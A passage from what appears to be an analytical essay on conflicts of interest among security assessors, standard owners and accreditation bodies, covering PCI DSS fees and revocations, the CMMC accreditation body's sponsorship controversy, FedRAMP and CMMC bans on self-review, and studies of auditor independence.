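These rules make it hard for one trade to outvote everyone else, but they have gaps. A large firm may assess some companies, advise others and buy certified services itself, so its category is a poor guide to its interests. Relying parties are often too scattered to fill their share of the seats. A cardholder gains almost nothing personally from a better PCI DSS, while a QSA may find it worth paying someone to attend every meeting. By the time a balanced committee votes, a few volunteers have usually chosen the structure and most of the wording. The PCI Council, NIST, the Defense Department and the AICPA write their documents under their own procedures, outside ANSI's process.

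Public comment has the same imbalance of effort. Critics can use it to expose a bad clause, but they get no vote. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reports that the AICPA's latest proposal for the SOC 2 criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The profession's own committee will then decide what to do with the replies.

Recusal means a member steps aside from a decision in which they have a personal stake. It works well for narrow questions, such as whether a competitor's product meets a clause, but badly for the text as a whole, because every assessor on the committee would have to leave for every vote. Some bodies restrict outside roles instead. Leslie Weinstein, a consultant who criticised Edens, told Nextgov that CMMC's accreditation body barred its directors from becoming assessors for two years but let them go on consulting.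 Weinstein wanted the ban to cover consulting too. She had an interest of her own, because she had recently joined HITRUST, an organisation she thought the Defense Department could have used instead.

### How one letter got round a committee

None of these safeguards helps much if a single member can speak for the committee, as happened in the Hydrolevel case. A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode, so the engineering society's code required a device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to a certain level. Nearly every American state had adopted the code. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel's rival device had a short delay so that the normal movement of the water would not shut the boiler down.

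In early 1971 McDonnell & Miller lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to Hydrolevel. McDonnell & Miller's vice-president, John James, then worked with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, on a letter from the company asking the society whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. A member of the society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, as usual, so Hardin answered a question he had helped write. The rules allowed him to reply without consulting the other members if he treated the answer as unofficial. The staff member signed Hardin's draft, which warned that, with a time delay, nobody could be sure the water would stay above a dangerous level.

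Hydrolevel found out in 1972 and asked for a correction. By then James had succeeded Hardin as chairman, and the subcommittee reaffirmed the substance of the first reply. The full story emerged only after press coverage and a Senate hearing. Hydrolevel sued, and every defendant except the society settled before trial.

The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three. Customers had reasonably taken the letter for the society's own view, and the majority thought that the threat of damages would make the society watch its volunteers more closely. The dissenters objected to extending antitrust liability so far for a non-profit body.

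The case shows that people can abuse the power to interpret a standard, and that a procedure meant to save time can hide the abuse. It is weaker evidence against assessors, because the sales at stake were McDonnell & Miller's. Someone close to an assessor did take part, since Hardin worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected boilers as well as insuring them.

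### Why standards bodies want assessors anyway

An assessor who has visited fifty companies knows things that a committee of officials does not. Suppose a draft requires companies to review their security logs "regularly". Some clients will review them daily and others once a year, and all will say that they comply. An assessor has probably dealt with this disagreement before and can advise the committee to specify an interval. Assessors can also warn that a requirement can't be tested in practice, or that clients meet it on paper without removing the danger. LRQA, an assessor, says in *Strengthening Payment Security Leadership* that it will use practical insights from its assessments to "influence and inform" the PCI Council. The Council lacks these insights, though critics may dislike the word "influence".

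Assessors who are kept out of drafting still influence how a standard is applied. Vague wording leaves more for each assessor to decide in private, where other interested parties cannot object. A client can then look for the assessor whose interpretation is most convenient. Assessors who help make the text clear may give up some of this discretion, which benefits those who rely on the certification.

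Other parties can also overrule or outvote assessors. The card brands can turn down any advice from the PCI roundtable, and federal officials control FedRAMP's requirements. Even in SOC 2, where the assessors' position is strongest, the AICPA's working groups include academics such as Efrim Boritz, an accounting professor. The New York CPAs' criticism also shows that accountants don't always agree with one another. Assessors have a long-term reason for restraint too, since customers will stop asking for a certificate they no longer trust.

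This is a good reason to consult assessors but a much weaker reason to let them decide, since a committee can hear about the log problem from a witness who has no vote. But under SOC 2, the accountants who supply the expertise also lead the drafting, and their association makes the final decision.

### Standards shaped by the companies under assessment

The better-documented cases of skewed standards involve vendors. Anderson and Fuloria describe two American standards for high-security locks, UL 437 and BHMA 156.30. Both required a lock to resist picking for a set time, but neither covered "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a cut-down key, turns it slightly and taps it so that the pins jump out of the way. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open covertly by such methods. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had, in effect, written the standards and tested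 against threats they could handle fairly easily.

One of the two standards came from an assessor, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products against standards it publishes and later set up a task force to rewrite those for locks. But the lack of a bumping test suited the lock makers more than UL, which could presumably have charged for running one. The other standard came from the lock makers' trade association and had ANSI's approval as an American National Standard, so ANSI's rules on balance had not ensured that it included a bumping test.

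In the late 1990s, according to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for the digital tachograph, which records a lorry's speed and its driver's hours, were insecure and would favour French suppliers. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited its industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then had to accept the French design or challenge the evaluation and so damage confidence in its own laboratories, and it accepted the design. The laboratory's approval protected the profile from criticism, but the laboratory had not written it. The paper cites only Anderson's own textbook for the episode.

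Both cases fit corrosive capture, in which the companies under assessment weaken the rules. They also suggest that vendors may be more dangerous than assessors when they help write a standard. A vendor with a weak product gains directly from a gap in the test, while an assessor may gain or lose from the gap, depending on how the assessor charges.

### How much direct evidence there is

There is very little direct evidence that assessors, as distinct from vendors, have changed a security standard in ways that harm relying parties. None of the documents on the PCI roundtable, FedRAMP's advisory committee, the CMMC working group or the SOC 2 task force shows assessors changing a requirement to benefit themselves at the public's expense. RFC-0002 comes closest, because in it FedRAMP openly proposed to relax some rules at the assessors' request. But FedRAMP also proposed to tighten others, and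 the rules governed the assessors' qualifications, not their clients' security.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few people have looked. Boritz and colleagues found that academic research on SOC 2 was rare and that articles in practitioner journals were mostly opinion. A researcher looking for it would need successive drafts, the comments on each and some record of who argued for which change, and would then have to show that the change left relying parties worse off. The current SOC 2 revision would be a good place to start. If the AICPA publishes the comments it receives, anyone can compare what the accounting firms asked for with what the final criteria require.

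## Standard owners and accreditation bodies that earn money from certification

An overseer's dependence on assessors is easiest to see when a body that owns a standard or licenses assessors gets part of its income from their fees. The body loses income if it removes a weak assessor, and it has a financial reason to want more companies to need certificates, whether or not the certificates help anyone.

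Somebody has to pay for training and checking assessors, so fees are not suspicious in themselves. The risk depends on how much income the overseer would lose by removing a firm, and on whether anyone who relies on the certificates can overrule the overseer.

### What the PCI Council charges

The PCI Security Standards Council charges assessors to enter the trade and again every year to stay in it. It also charges laboratories, software vendors and its own members. These are some of the prices on the fee schedule that PCI SSC had on its website in May 2026:

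| Who pays | What for | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| QSA firm | Entry to one large region, such as the US or Europe | $29,000 |
| QSA firm | Each later year in that region | $14,500 |
| QSA firm, per employee | First training, then yearly retraining | $3,600, then $2,200 |
| Approved scanning vendor, which checks merchants' systems over the internet | Yearly test of its scanning service | $16,500 |
| Testing laboratory | Yearly management fee, plus $6,000 for each programme | $18,000 |
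| Payment software vendor | Listing a new product | $3,300 |
| Principal member | Membership, priced by the company's size | $20,000 to $50,000 |

At these prices, a firm with 100 QSAs working in all six of the Council's regions would pay $292,500 a year, and one with five QSAs working only in the US would pay $25,500. Integrity360 counted 421 assessor companies. If each were a QSA firm working in one region, together they would pay $3 million to $6 million a year in regional fees, excluding training fees.

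Training probably brings in much more. PCI SSC says it trained 7,539 people in 2025, but its courses cost from $100 to $4,000, so that number can't give a reliable total for training income. Its annual report contains no income figures and it does not appear to publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell what share of its budget comes from assessors. The share matters because the six card brands control PCI SSC and could presumably cover the lost income if it removed a large assessor firm.

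The Council also sells memberships that give members a role in its decisions. Principal members help with its strategic planning and "have direct input into Council initiatives". Ordinary members, who pay $4,000 a year, comment on drafts and can stand for the Board of Advisors, which votes on new standards and major revisions before the Council releases them.

### CMMC's accreditation body looks for money

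Under a contract of 25 November 2020, released by Washington Headquarters Services (2020), the Defense Department made CMMC's accreditation body the exclusive accreditor, and the body agreed to do the work "gratuitously". It was a non-profit run by volunteers and received no budget from the department, so it had to raise its income from the trade it supervised. It charged firms that applied to become assessors. Nextgov reported that it also charged consultants called registered practitioners, who could use the CMMC logo in their marketing after taking basic online training and signing a code of conduct.

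In September 2020, shortly before that contract, the body had tried to sell sponsorships through a five-tier "Partner Program" posted on its website, according to FedScoop's *CMMC board offers questionable ‘partner program,’ but quickly backtracks*. The Bronze tier cost $5,000 and had 50 places, and the Diamond tier cost $500,000 and had three, so those two tiers alone could have raised $1.75 million. Inside Cybersecurity's *CMMC accreditation body removes information on sponsorships, prompting DOD response on ‘transparency’* reported that the body would promote its sponsors as leaders in cybersecurity, and that even the cheapest tier bought a higher position in its online marketplace of assessors, consultants and training publishers.

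Other standards bodies also take sponsors' money. The PCI Council's community meetings, for example, had 43 sponsors in 2025. The CMMC offer was more troubling because the body making it also decided who could become an assessor, and a contractor looking for an assessor could easily have thought that a sponsor's paid position reflected its quality.

People in the industry and on the body's board objected almost at once, and the body took the page down "pending revision". Two people told FedScoop nobody had consulted the full board. The Defense Department said it had not known about the plan. Katie Arrington, the official who led CMMC, called the wish to lower training costs admirable but said the department could not condone sponsorships. Robert Metzger, a Washington lawyer, suspected inexperience more than fraud.

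The chairman, Ty Schieber, and the head of communications, Mark Berman, soon left their posts. FedScoop's *CMMC board ousts chairman and other top member* reported that the board had voted them off, and several unnamed people described a tense vote over the Partner Program. The department replied that the two men "left of their own accord". Schieber told FCW's *Shakeup at CMMC board* that he had resigned effective 11 September because it was time for new leadership. Berman also denied being ousted. He said he had submitted his resignation before a board meeting that he did not attend, but also that he was still on the board while he handed over his duties.

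Nobody has published minutes showing whether the board voted the two men out or they left voluntarily. FedScoop's sources were anonymous, while the department and the two men had reason to make the departures look voluntary. The board may also have voted after the men had already offered to leave, in which case both accounts would be partly right. The sponsorships were probably not the only cause, since FedScoop also reported that a director had tried in July, during slow contract talks with the department, to file a motion to remove Schieber.

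Karlton Johnson, the vice-chairman, took over. Eric Noonan, who ran the security company CyberSheath, told FCW that the conflicts came from the scheme's design rather than from particular directors, since the scheme placed a private body between the department and its suppliers.

By April 2021 the argument had moved to the directors' own businesses. Several directors owned or worked for consultancies, and Regan Edens's recommendation of PreVeil had drawn attention to them. Leslie Weinstein, the consultant who criticised Edens, worried that a contractor who hired a director might obtain inside information and, in a dispute with its assessor, would know someone with power over that assessor's future. Johnson, who headed a consulting firm, answered that the department had chosen to draw the board from industry and supervised the board's activities. Nextgov reported no case of a director interfering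 in an assessment.

### The rules that followed

The federal regulations now deal with several of these complaints. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Accreditation Body* requires the body's directors, employees and committee members to report in writing any actual, potential or perceived conflict to the Defense Department's CMMC office. The office must approve the body's policies on conflicts of interest, professional conduct and ethics before they take effect.

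The department has less power over the body's plans for raising money. The body must send the CMMC office its plans for every possible source of revenue, including fees, memberships and partnerships, but the clause does not require the office to approve them. Officials would learn of another Partner Program, but they might have to stop it by other means, such as the conflict-of-interest policy.

Anyone who leaves the board or staff must wait a year before working with the body again or taking part in the CMMC activities described in the same part of the regulations. That part covers accreditation, assessment and training, so it is less clear whether a former director could sell advice during the year. The body's policy must also require everyone in the scheme to avoid activities that could create an actual or perceived conflict of interest. This seems to cover a serving director who sells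 CMMC advice, although the regulation does not mention this case. A separate clause bars consultants from assessing a client they helped prepare in the previous three years.

These rules do not change the body's income. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) lists an application fee and an activation fee among the 12 requirements that a firm must meet to become a C3PAO. The auditors looked at 11 C3PAOs and found that the accreditation body had authorised all of them without adequately verifying that each had a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead on its staff or under contract. For four, it had not checked that the quality control lead was certified, and for two, it had not kept a signed agreement and code of conduct.

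The body had made sure all 11 paid their fees. Although the contrast looks bad, a payment is much easier to check than somebody's qualifications. The inspector general blamed the Defense Department's lack of any process for checking the body's work, not the fees. When the audit came out, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved because officials disagreed with them or had not fully addressed them.

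The Cyber AB, as the body now calls itself, also has a stake in the mandate, which creates its assessors' work and therefore its own fees. When it told the department that CMMC was working as designed, it was defending that source of income, though it may still have been right.

### Owners that sell the test themselves

Some standard owners also sell the assessments. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical goods for American fire insurers in 1894. It later wrote safety standards and charged manufacturers for testing against them, so each new standard could create more paid testing. In 2012 UL moved its testing into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions. Since 2022 a non-profit called UL Standards & Engagement has written the standards.

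The separation between UL Standards & Engagement and UL Solutions is incomplete because the non-profit owned the company. When UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, UL Standards & Engagement sold some of its shares but kept control. It therefore still gained from demand for testing, although manufacturers can often have a competing laboratory test their products to a UL standard.

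Wurldtech, a Canadian company that General Electric bought in 2014, devised the Achilles tests for industrial controllers, sold the testing equipment, and issued the certificates. Industrial controllers are the small computers that run pumps and valves in refineries and power stations. The tests bombarded a controller with malformed network traffic to see whether it kept working.

On structure alone, Achilles has a worse conflict of interest than PCI, but Anderson and Fuloria viewed it favourably because the plant owners who wanted the certificates would bear the loss if a controller failed. A refinery owner has good reason to notice a weak test and enough buying power to insist on a better one. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that certified controllers failed less often.

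The same argument may help explain why the Partner Program collapsed so quickly. The Defense Department relies on CMMC certificates, suffers when a supplier loses its drawings, and could withdraw its recognition of the accreditation body. Cardholders have no such power over the PCI Council, though the card brands do. The security consultant Rich Mogull complained in *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) that PCI pushed all the liability for card security onto retailers and processors. If he was right, the brands have less reason than a refinery owner to worry about a lax assessor.

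### How often assessors lose their status

In 2007 the PCI Council left the card brands to deal with breaches. Bob Russo, its general manager, told Vaas that the council had neither the means nor the intention to investigate an assessor whose client turned out to be insecure. The following year the council started a quality programme, and its staff read samples of assessors' reports with the clients' details removed.

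On 3 August 2011 the Council revoked the QSA and PA-QSA status of Chief Security Officers, an Arizona firm. PCI SSC's *PCI Security Standards Council statement on revoking QSA and PA-QSA status* (2011) gave no reason beyond a failure to meet the Council's standards. According to Dark Reading's *PCI QSA status revocation a shot across the bow for QSAs*, the firm had not corrected its faults to the Council's satisfaction. In SC Magazine's *PCI Council revokes company's QSA status*, Richard Mackey, who worked for another QSA firm, said he had not heard of any other revocation. Russo said that some firms had left the programme voluntarily and that the Council had put several others into remediation.

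Remediation is a form of probation. Under PCI SSC's *QSA Qualification Requirements v4.0*, issued in March 2021, the assessor firm signs an agreement and pays a fee, and the Council shows its name in red on the public list. The firm can normally keep assessing clients during remediation. If it refuses remediation or fails to improve, it may lose its status, but it can apply again after two years. The Council therefore collects a fee for remediation and keeps receiving the firm's yearly payments, which would end if it revoked the firm's status.

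A merchant may not know how to interpret an assessor firm's name shown in red, which means the firm is in remediation. PCI SSC's *Qualified Security Assessors* defines this status as a finding that the firm has violated the Council's requirements. But PCI SSC's *QSA Remediation Statement* declares "full confidence" in every QSA on the Council's website, and explains that the fault may be anything from poor documentation to lapsed insurance.

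The Council has put at least one of its biggest assessors, Trustwave, into remediation. Digital Transactions' *PCI Council Puts Trustwave’s Payment-Software Assessment Practice ‘In Remediation’* reported that Trustwave was then the only one of 79 firms assessing payment software with that status. Trustwave kept working, and its larger business of assessing merchants was unaffected. Neither the Council nor Trustwave explained what had gone wrong.

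FedRAMP's 2026 rules are stricter as written, since a second revocation is permanent. Assessors with lesser problems must submit a corrective action plan, as Kratos had to. Future revocations will need careful reading, because FedRAMP can also remove a firm for doing too few assessments, which may only mean it has too few clients.

The best-known evidence on the Common Criteria comes from *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), in which Murdoch, Bond and Anderson wrote that they knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence. They added that strict laboratories complained of losing business. Their remark about licences was not based on a complete count, and laboratories may have lost licences since 2012.

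### Why revocation is rare

It is hard to believe that assessors are so good that overseers seldom find serious problems, because FedRAMP has complained to its assessors about inaccurate and incomplete testing. Entry requirements and yearly examinations should still keep out some of the worst firms.

Removing an assessor also hurts its clients. Mackey pointed out in 2011 that revoking Chief Security Officers' status meant extra cost and delay for merchants the firm was still assessing, and cast doubt on its earlier work. Even an overseer that takes no fees would have this reason to be lenient. The reason is strongest when assessors are scarce, as in 2020, when CMMC's accreditation body was training its first assessors for about 300,000 contractors. It should be weaker in PCI, where merchants can choose from hundreds of firms.

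Fees are a less convincing explanation for most firms. The PCI Council would hardly miss $25,500 a year from a small QSA, though it might well hesitate to lose ten times that from a large one. The government bodies that license Common Criteria laboratories are less likely to depend on them for income, yet Murdoch and colleagues knew of no revocations there either. Some firms also leave before anyone can remove them, so overseers have pushed out more assessors than the number of revocations suggests.

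The most likely explanation is that overseers dislike disrupting clients, and that fees make them more reluctant when the assessor is large. To test this, a researcher would need to compare how an overseer treated large and small firms that made similar mistakes. That is impossible when the overseer keeps its reasons private, as the PCI Council did with both Chief Security Officers and Trustwave.

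## Advising a client and then assessing it

Overseers seldom remove an assessor, so it matters a lot what they let it sell to the companies it assesses. Many assessors sell advice on how to pass, and some will also make the repairs a company needs to pass.

A firm that both advises a client and assesses it faces two opposite temptations, and which is stronger depends on whether the assessment comes before or after the other work. Suppose a merchant pays an assessor $40,000 for an assessment, and the assessor could earn another $100,000 by replacing the merchant's firewalls. Before the replacement, the assessor gains by failing the old firewalls, even if they are adequate. Afterward, it has a reason to pass the new ones, because failing them would mean telling the merchant that its own $100,000 job was not good enough.

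Needless repairs cost the client money but may make its systems slightly safer. A lenient assessment of the assessor's own work mostly harms relying parties, who rarely know who did the repairs. Clients are also far more likely to complain about a bill than about passing an assessment, so a scheme owner that depends on complaints will hear much more about overselling than about leniency.

### The argument over PCI repair work

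In 2007, within a year of the PCI Security Standards Council's founding, the payment card industry argued about whether QSAs should fix the systems they assessed. The Council had no formal policy against it, according to American Banker's *Conflict-of-Interest Debate Brewing Over PCI Standard*. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, warned that assessors would end up certifying their own work, and that they could "broaden the scope of what's assessed so they can sell more services". She said the Council hadn't learned anything from the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, after which regulators had made auditors keep auditing apart from consulting.

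Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, answered that no company under assessment had complained to him. The lack of complaints is some evidence against overselling, although a merchant without security staff might not recognise a needless repair. It provides almost no evidence about leniency, since a merchant that got an easy pass had no reason to report it.

Russo added that merchants could make the repairs themselves, and that many of the largest did so before the assessor came back to check. Others wanted a "one-stop shop", which he thought would probably cost them less than hiring three or four companies. He may well have been right, because each new firm has to learn the merchant's network. But the merchant keeps that saving, and cardholders bear part of the added risk.

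Assessors pointed to their reputations as a safeguard. Mark Lippman of Arsenal Security Group, a QSA, told American Banker that his company had never both advised and assessed the same client, but that he would usually have no objection to doing so. He argued that an assessor that ignored a problem would be liable after a breach and could lose its QSA status. That threat was probably weaker than he suggested, because the Council rarely revokes an assessor's status and a breach does not by itself prove that the assessment was lax. Fear of a breach also does not discourage an assessor from finding too many faults.

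Evan Tegethoff of Accuvant, which had done both jobs for a few clients, said his firm explained the conflict and let the merchant decide. He also said that a QSA could breach its contract by pushing a service specifically for PCI compliance, and that QSAs had to mention any repair work in their reports. Disclosure in the report is a better safeguard than the merchant's consent, because it reaches the bank or card brand, which could ask for a second opinion. The merchant is consenting to a risk that falls largely on other people.

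One critic, Chris Noell, thought that whoever did the audit should not also fix the problems it found. He ran TruComply, which sold PCI advice but no assessments, so he would have gained from a stricter rule. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission was still asking PCI assessors what else they sold.

### What studies of financial auditors found

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Many people thought the fees for other work had made Andersen lenient, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Researchers who compared large numbers of companies found much weaker evidence that consulting had corrupted audits.

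*The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) came closest to confirming the suspicion. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also made larger discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment and that they can use to make profits look better.

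Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) then repeated the analysis with a measure of accruals that accounted for each company's performance. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* reported no systematic evidence that consulting fees had compromised auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress, where a strict auditor may have to warn that the client could fail. They found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give that warning.

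*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, comes closest to testing self-review. They compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not, and separated the auditors' non-audit fees by type of work. An auditor who designs a client's accounting system and then relies on its figures is in much the same position as a QSA who installs a firewall and then tests it. Yet fees for designing accounting systems had no consistent link with later corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, and those that bought unspecified other services had more.

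There are several likely reasons why the results conflict:

- Researchers cannot observe a lax audit directly. They use signs such as accruals, warnings and corrections, and each captures a different kind of failure.
- Companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from those that don't. A company in the middle of a merger needs more advice and also has stranger accounts, whatever its auditor does.
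- An auditor who has advised a client knows it better. That could improve the audit enough to hide some of the harm from the conflict, which may be why tax work looks beneficial.
- An auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of winning consulting work next year, and this year's fees do not show that hope.

These studies weaken Litan's comparison, but they don't settle the question for security certification. Shareholders can sue a listed company's auditor, and accounts that prove wrong are corrected publicly. Security certification has no close equivalent to such corrections, so a lenient assessor is less likely to get caught. The laboratory evidence is also less reassuring than the fee data, since Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that merely being affiliated with one side easily swayed people's judgments.

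### Whom the rules bar, and for how long

PCI, FedRAMP and CMMC all now restrict self-review, but only PCI generally lets a firm install a security control and then assess it without a waiting period. The PCI Security Standards Council gives its rule in a published answer, *Is a QSA Employee that designs, develops, or implements specific controls*. FedRAMP's rule took effect in July 2026, and CMMC's is in the federal regulations on the accreditation body's code of conduct.

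| | PCI DSS | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule bars | An employee who recommended, designed, developed, provided or implemented a security control | An assessor firm that supplied advice or consulting | People and firms in the scheme that helped the client prepare for any CMMC assessment |
| From what | Assessing that control, or any requirement it affects | Assessing the same cloud offering | Taking part in the client's Level 2 certification assessment |
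| For how long | No stated limit | 2 years after the advice | 3 years |
| Who can still do the work | A colleague at the same firm who had no part in the control | Another firm | A firm that did not prepare the client |
| Stated exceptions | None | Pilots and other limited processes that FedRAMP announces | None |

PCI's rule limits bias from pride better than bias from money. The colleague who tests the firewall did not choose it and may be keen to find its faults. But both employees work for the same firm, which could lose the client and perhaps have to refund the job if the firewall fails. The PCI Security Standards Council requires the firm to document how it keeps the two roles apart, which can show who did each job but not whether a manager asked the second employee to be lenient.

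FedRAMP bars an entire firm from assessing a cloud offering it has advised on, so one employee cannot assess an offering that a colleague advised on. But the ban applies only to that offering, so a cloud provider with two services could take advice on one from the firm that assesses the other. The firm would not be reviewing its own work, though it would still want to keep the provider happy.

CMMC's ban is the longest of the fixed periods, and it covers all of a client's systems, including those the consultant never worked on. eCFR applies the code of conduct to "individuals, entities, and groups" that carry out assessments, so it binds firms as well as their staff. If a consultant prepared a factory last year and now works for a C3PAO, she must stay off the team that assesses it, but the clause does not say whether her new employer must turn the factory away. Such job changes are likely,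 because CMMC trains the same people for both roles. According to eCFR, a CMMC Certified Professional learns to advise clients and may also join an assessment team, where a certified assessor makes all the final decisions.

FedRAMP used to describe its own rule inconsistently. Its *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide* (2022) quoted the two-year limit, but stated just below it that a firm could "never" assess a provider after advising it. The 2024 version says instead that a firm can never do so "immediately after" advising the provider.

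The fixed bans stop firms from passing their own work, but do little to reduce the temptation to find faults they could then be paid to fix. Under the FedRAMP guide, a cloud provider that fails its readiness assessment, a preliminary check of whether it is likely to be certified, may hire the firm that failed it to help fix the problems, as long as a different firm does the next assessment. An assessor that prefers consulting therefore gains from a harsh first verdict, although it gives up the client's assessment fees for two years. The CMMC clause also does not stop a C3PAO from advising a contractor it has finished assessing, though the more general duty to avoid perceived conflicts might.

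PCI is stricter here, perhaps because of the early complaints about overselling. Under PCI SSC's 2021 requirements, a QSA that recommends its own product as a remedy must also recommend competing products. It may not imply that the standard requires its products, or use its listing to market services that the client does not need for compliance. Enforcing these rules depends on someone noticing violations, and the client, who is best placed to notice them, may not know what the standard requires.

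Some assessors go further than PCI requires. A-LIGN's *Impartiality, Inquiries, and Audit Methodology* promises that the firm will not audit clients for which it has performed other services. This is the company's own account of its conduct, but it suggests that a firm can do well without selling the same client both audits and other services. A-LIGN also works under FedRAMP, ISO and accountants' rules, so one strict policy may simply be easier to run than several looser ones.

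### Compliance software and sister companies

An assessor can advise a client through software as well as through consultants. Compliance software collects evidence from a client's systems, lists what is missing and may write much of the documentation that an assessor later reads. If the assessor sells that software, it can't fault the documents without also faulting its own product, and it might lose a yearly subscription by doing so.

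A2LA, which accredits FedRAMP's assessors, addresses this in its document R311. As the 2024 FedRAMP guide quotes it, a tool that an assessor owns or developed counts as consulting if it gives the cloud provider any direct service or support. The assessor may not assess a provider that has used such a tool "for any purpose". If the tool belongs to a company affiliated with the assessor or with its managers, employees or subcontractors, the assessor can still assess the provider. But it must explain in writing how it stays impartial, and both A2LA and FedRAMP must approve the explanation.

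A2LA's public summary made the rule sound milder than it was. As reported in MeriTalk's *A2LA Updates FedRAMP Requirements Policy*, the summary does not mention a ban. It calls for an approved explanation even when the assessor owns the tool, so anyone who read only the summary could have thought that an approved explanation was enough.

PCI would allow the same sale. Under the 2021 rules, PCI SSC requires a QSA to disclose in the Report on Compliance any of its own security products that the client uses, and any others it configured or manages, including firewalls, encryption and antivirus software. CMMC's three-year clause does not mention software, so a C3PAO that sold a contractor a documentation tool could argue that it had never "served as a consultant". The clause on perceived conflicts is a stronger basis for prohibiting the sale.

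The same problem arises when an assessor's sister company supplies consultants instead of software. Suppose one investor owns both a consultancy and an assessor, and the consultancy prepares a client that the assessor then examines. The investor loses money if the client fails and blames the consultancy, even though the assessor isn't reviewing its own firm's work. PCI has little basis for objecting, since it would let a single firm do both jobs. It forbids a QSA to assess a company that is under the same control as the QSA or in which the QSA holds any investment, but neither rule covers this client.

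FedRAMP's two-year ban applies to advice that the assessor supplied, but neither the ban nor the parts of R311 in the guide state whether a sister company's advice counts. It would be odd to require two bodies to approve the sister company's software but none to approve its consultants. CMMC's reference to "groups" might cover companies with the same owner, but it could also mean something looser, such as a committee.

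### Advice during the assessment

Assessors and clients spend days talking to each other, and some of what the assessor says will help the client. FedRAMP welcomes this in its 2026 guidance. It tells assessors that "collaboration does not weaken independence" as long as they keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims and report disagreements plainly.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) turns the guidance into a rule. An assessor may share advice on techniques that would improve the provider's security, or how the provider tests and reports on that security, unless the advice is likely to compromise the assessment's objectivity. Providers may also ask for such advice. For example, FedRAMP says an assessor may not tell a provider that "if you implement it like this then you will pass".

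Acceptable and unacceptable advice are easy to tell apart in extreme cases. An assessor who explains that a log file does not show which server it came from is asking for better evidence. Promising to accept a particular setting, however, amounts to selling a pass. Most useful advice falls somewhere between. If the assessor suggests that administrators use a second password device, the provider will probably buy the devices and expect credit for them, even without a promise.

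The permission to give advice during an assessment is also hard to reconcile with the two-year ban. An assessor that advises a provider this year and returns next year will be checking some of its own suggestions. If that advice counted as consulting, the ban would prevent the assessor from returning. FedRAMP presumably does not intend that, but its rules do not explain how much advice turns an assessment into consulting.

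This conflict matters less when FedRAMP assesses the service directly, because the assessor then doesn't recommend an outcome and has less to offer in return for the provider's goodwill. But the rule also lets assessors advise providers under the older route, where they usually make a recommendation. FedRAMP's claim that collaboration does not weaken independence is therefore too broad, though discussing unclear evidence is harmless on either route.

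CMMC, by contrast, forbids its assessors to tell clients how to fix the problems they find. In *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments*, Heuchert and Hastings (2026) interviewed two lead assessors, whom they call Timothy and John, about working under this ban. They recruited both through an online community for CMMC assessors and interviewed each for about an hour. Both assessors had taken part in at least five assessments under the ban.

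Timothy, who had carried out more than 80 assessments against SP 800-171, said clients had asked him for consulting in at least half of them. He thought a contractor almost needed months of consulting to get ready, yet he supported the ban. "If you allow consultation, it becomes pay-to-play," he said. He knew that FedRAMP's assessors could make suggestions and did not want the same in CMMC. John said clients had asked him for advice too, usually while he was planning an assessment, but he had not found it difficult to stay within the rules. He compared self-review to marking your own paper, which always looks better than when somebody else marks it.

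Heuchert and Hastings conclude that CMMC should keep the ban but explain it better to contractors before the assessment starts, and train assessors to ask questions that don't hint at the answer. They call their study exploratory. Two experienced volunteers cannot represent all C3PAOs, and an assessor is unlikely to admit to a researcher that he broke the code of conduct. The ban also protects both volunteers from unpaid requests for help, which may be part of its appeal. The volunteers' accounts are useful evidence that clients push for advice, but they can't show whether CMMC's verdicts are more accurate than FedRAMP's.

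### Firms that refer clients to each other

If contractors need months of help and their assessor may not provide it, another firm will. Suppose two firms each sell both consulting and assessments, and each refers its consulting clients to the other for assessment. Neither firm assesses a client it advised, so both comply with the two-year and three-year bans. But each depends on the other for work, and a firm that failed the other's clients might soon stop receiving them.

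This arrangement may be worse than open self-review in one respect, because it looks independent. PCI at least makes a QSA disclose its own products in its report. PCI's ban on inducements covers gifts and services to customers and the Council's staff, but does not mention payments to another security firm. FedRAMP requires that a provider's demands not influence the assessment, but here the pressure comes from a consultant. The closest CMMC rule is again the duty to avoid anything that could create a perceived conflict of interest.

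Many referrals are innocent. A consultant who has watched several assessors at work knows which are competent, and a small contractor has few other ways to find out. Knowing how many referrals two firms make, and whether they go both ways, would help an overseer tell good advice from a mutual favour. But none of these clauses requires a client to name the firm that prepared it for assessment, so an overseer could read every report from both firms without noticing that they share clients.

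## Common Criteria laboratories chosen and paid by the vendor

An assessor that sells no advice can still be lenient with a client, because the client chose it and can choose another next time. The Common Criteria are a good case for studying this conflict because government staff once did the evaluations and later handed most of them to laboratories that vendors hire.

### From government evaluators to commercial laboratories

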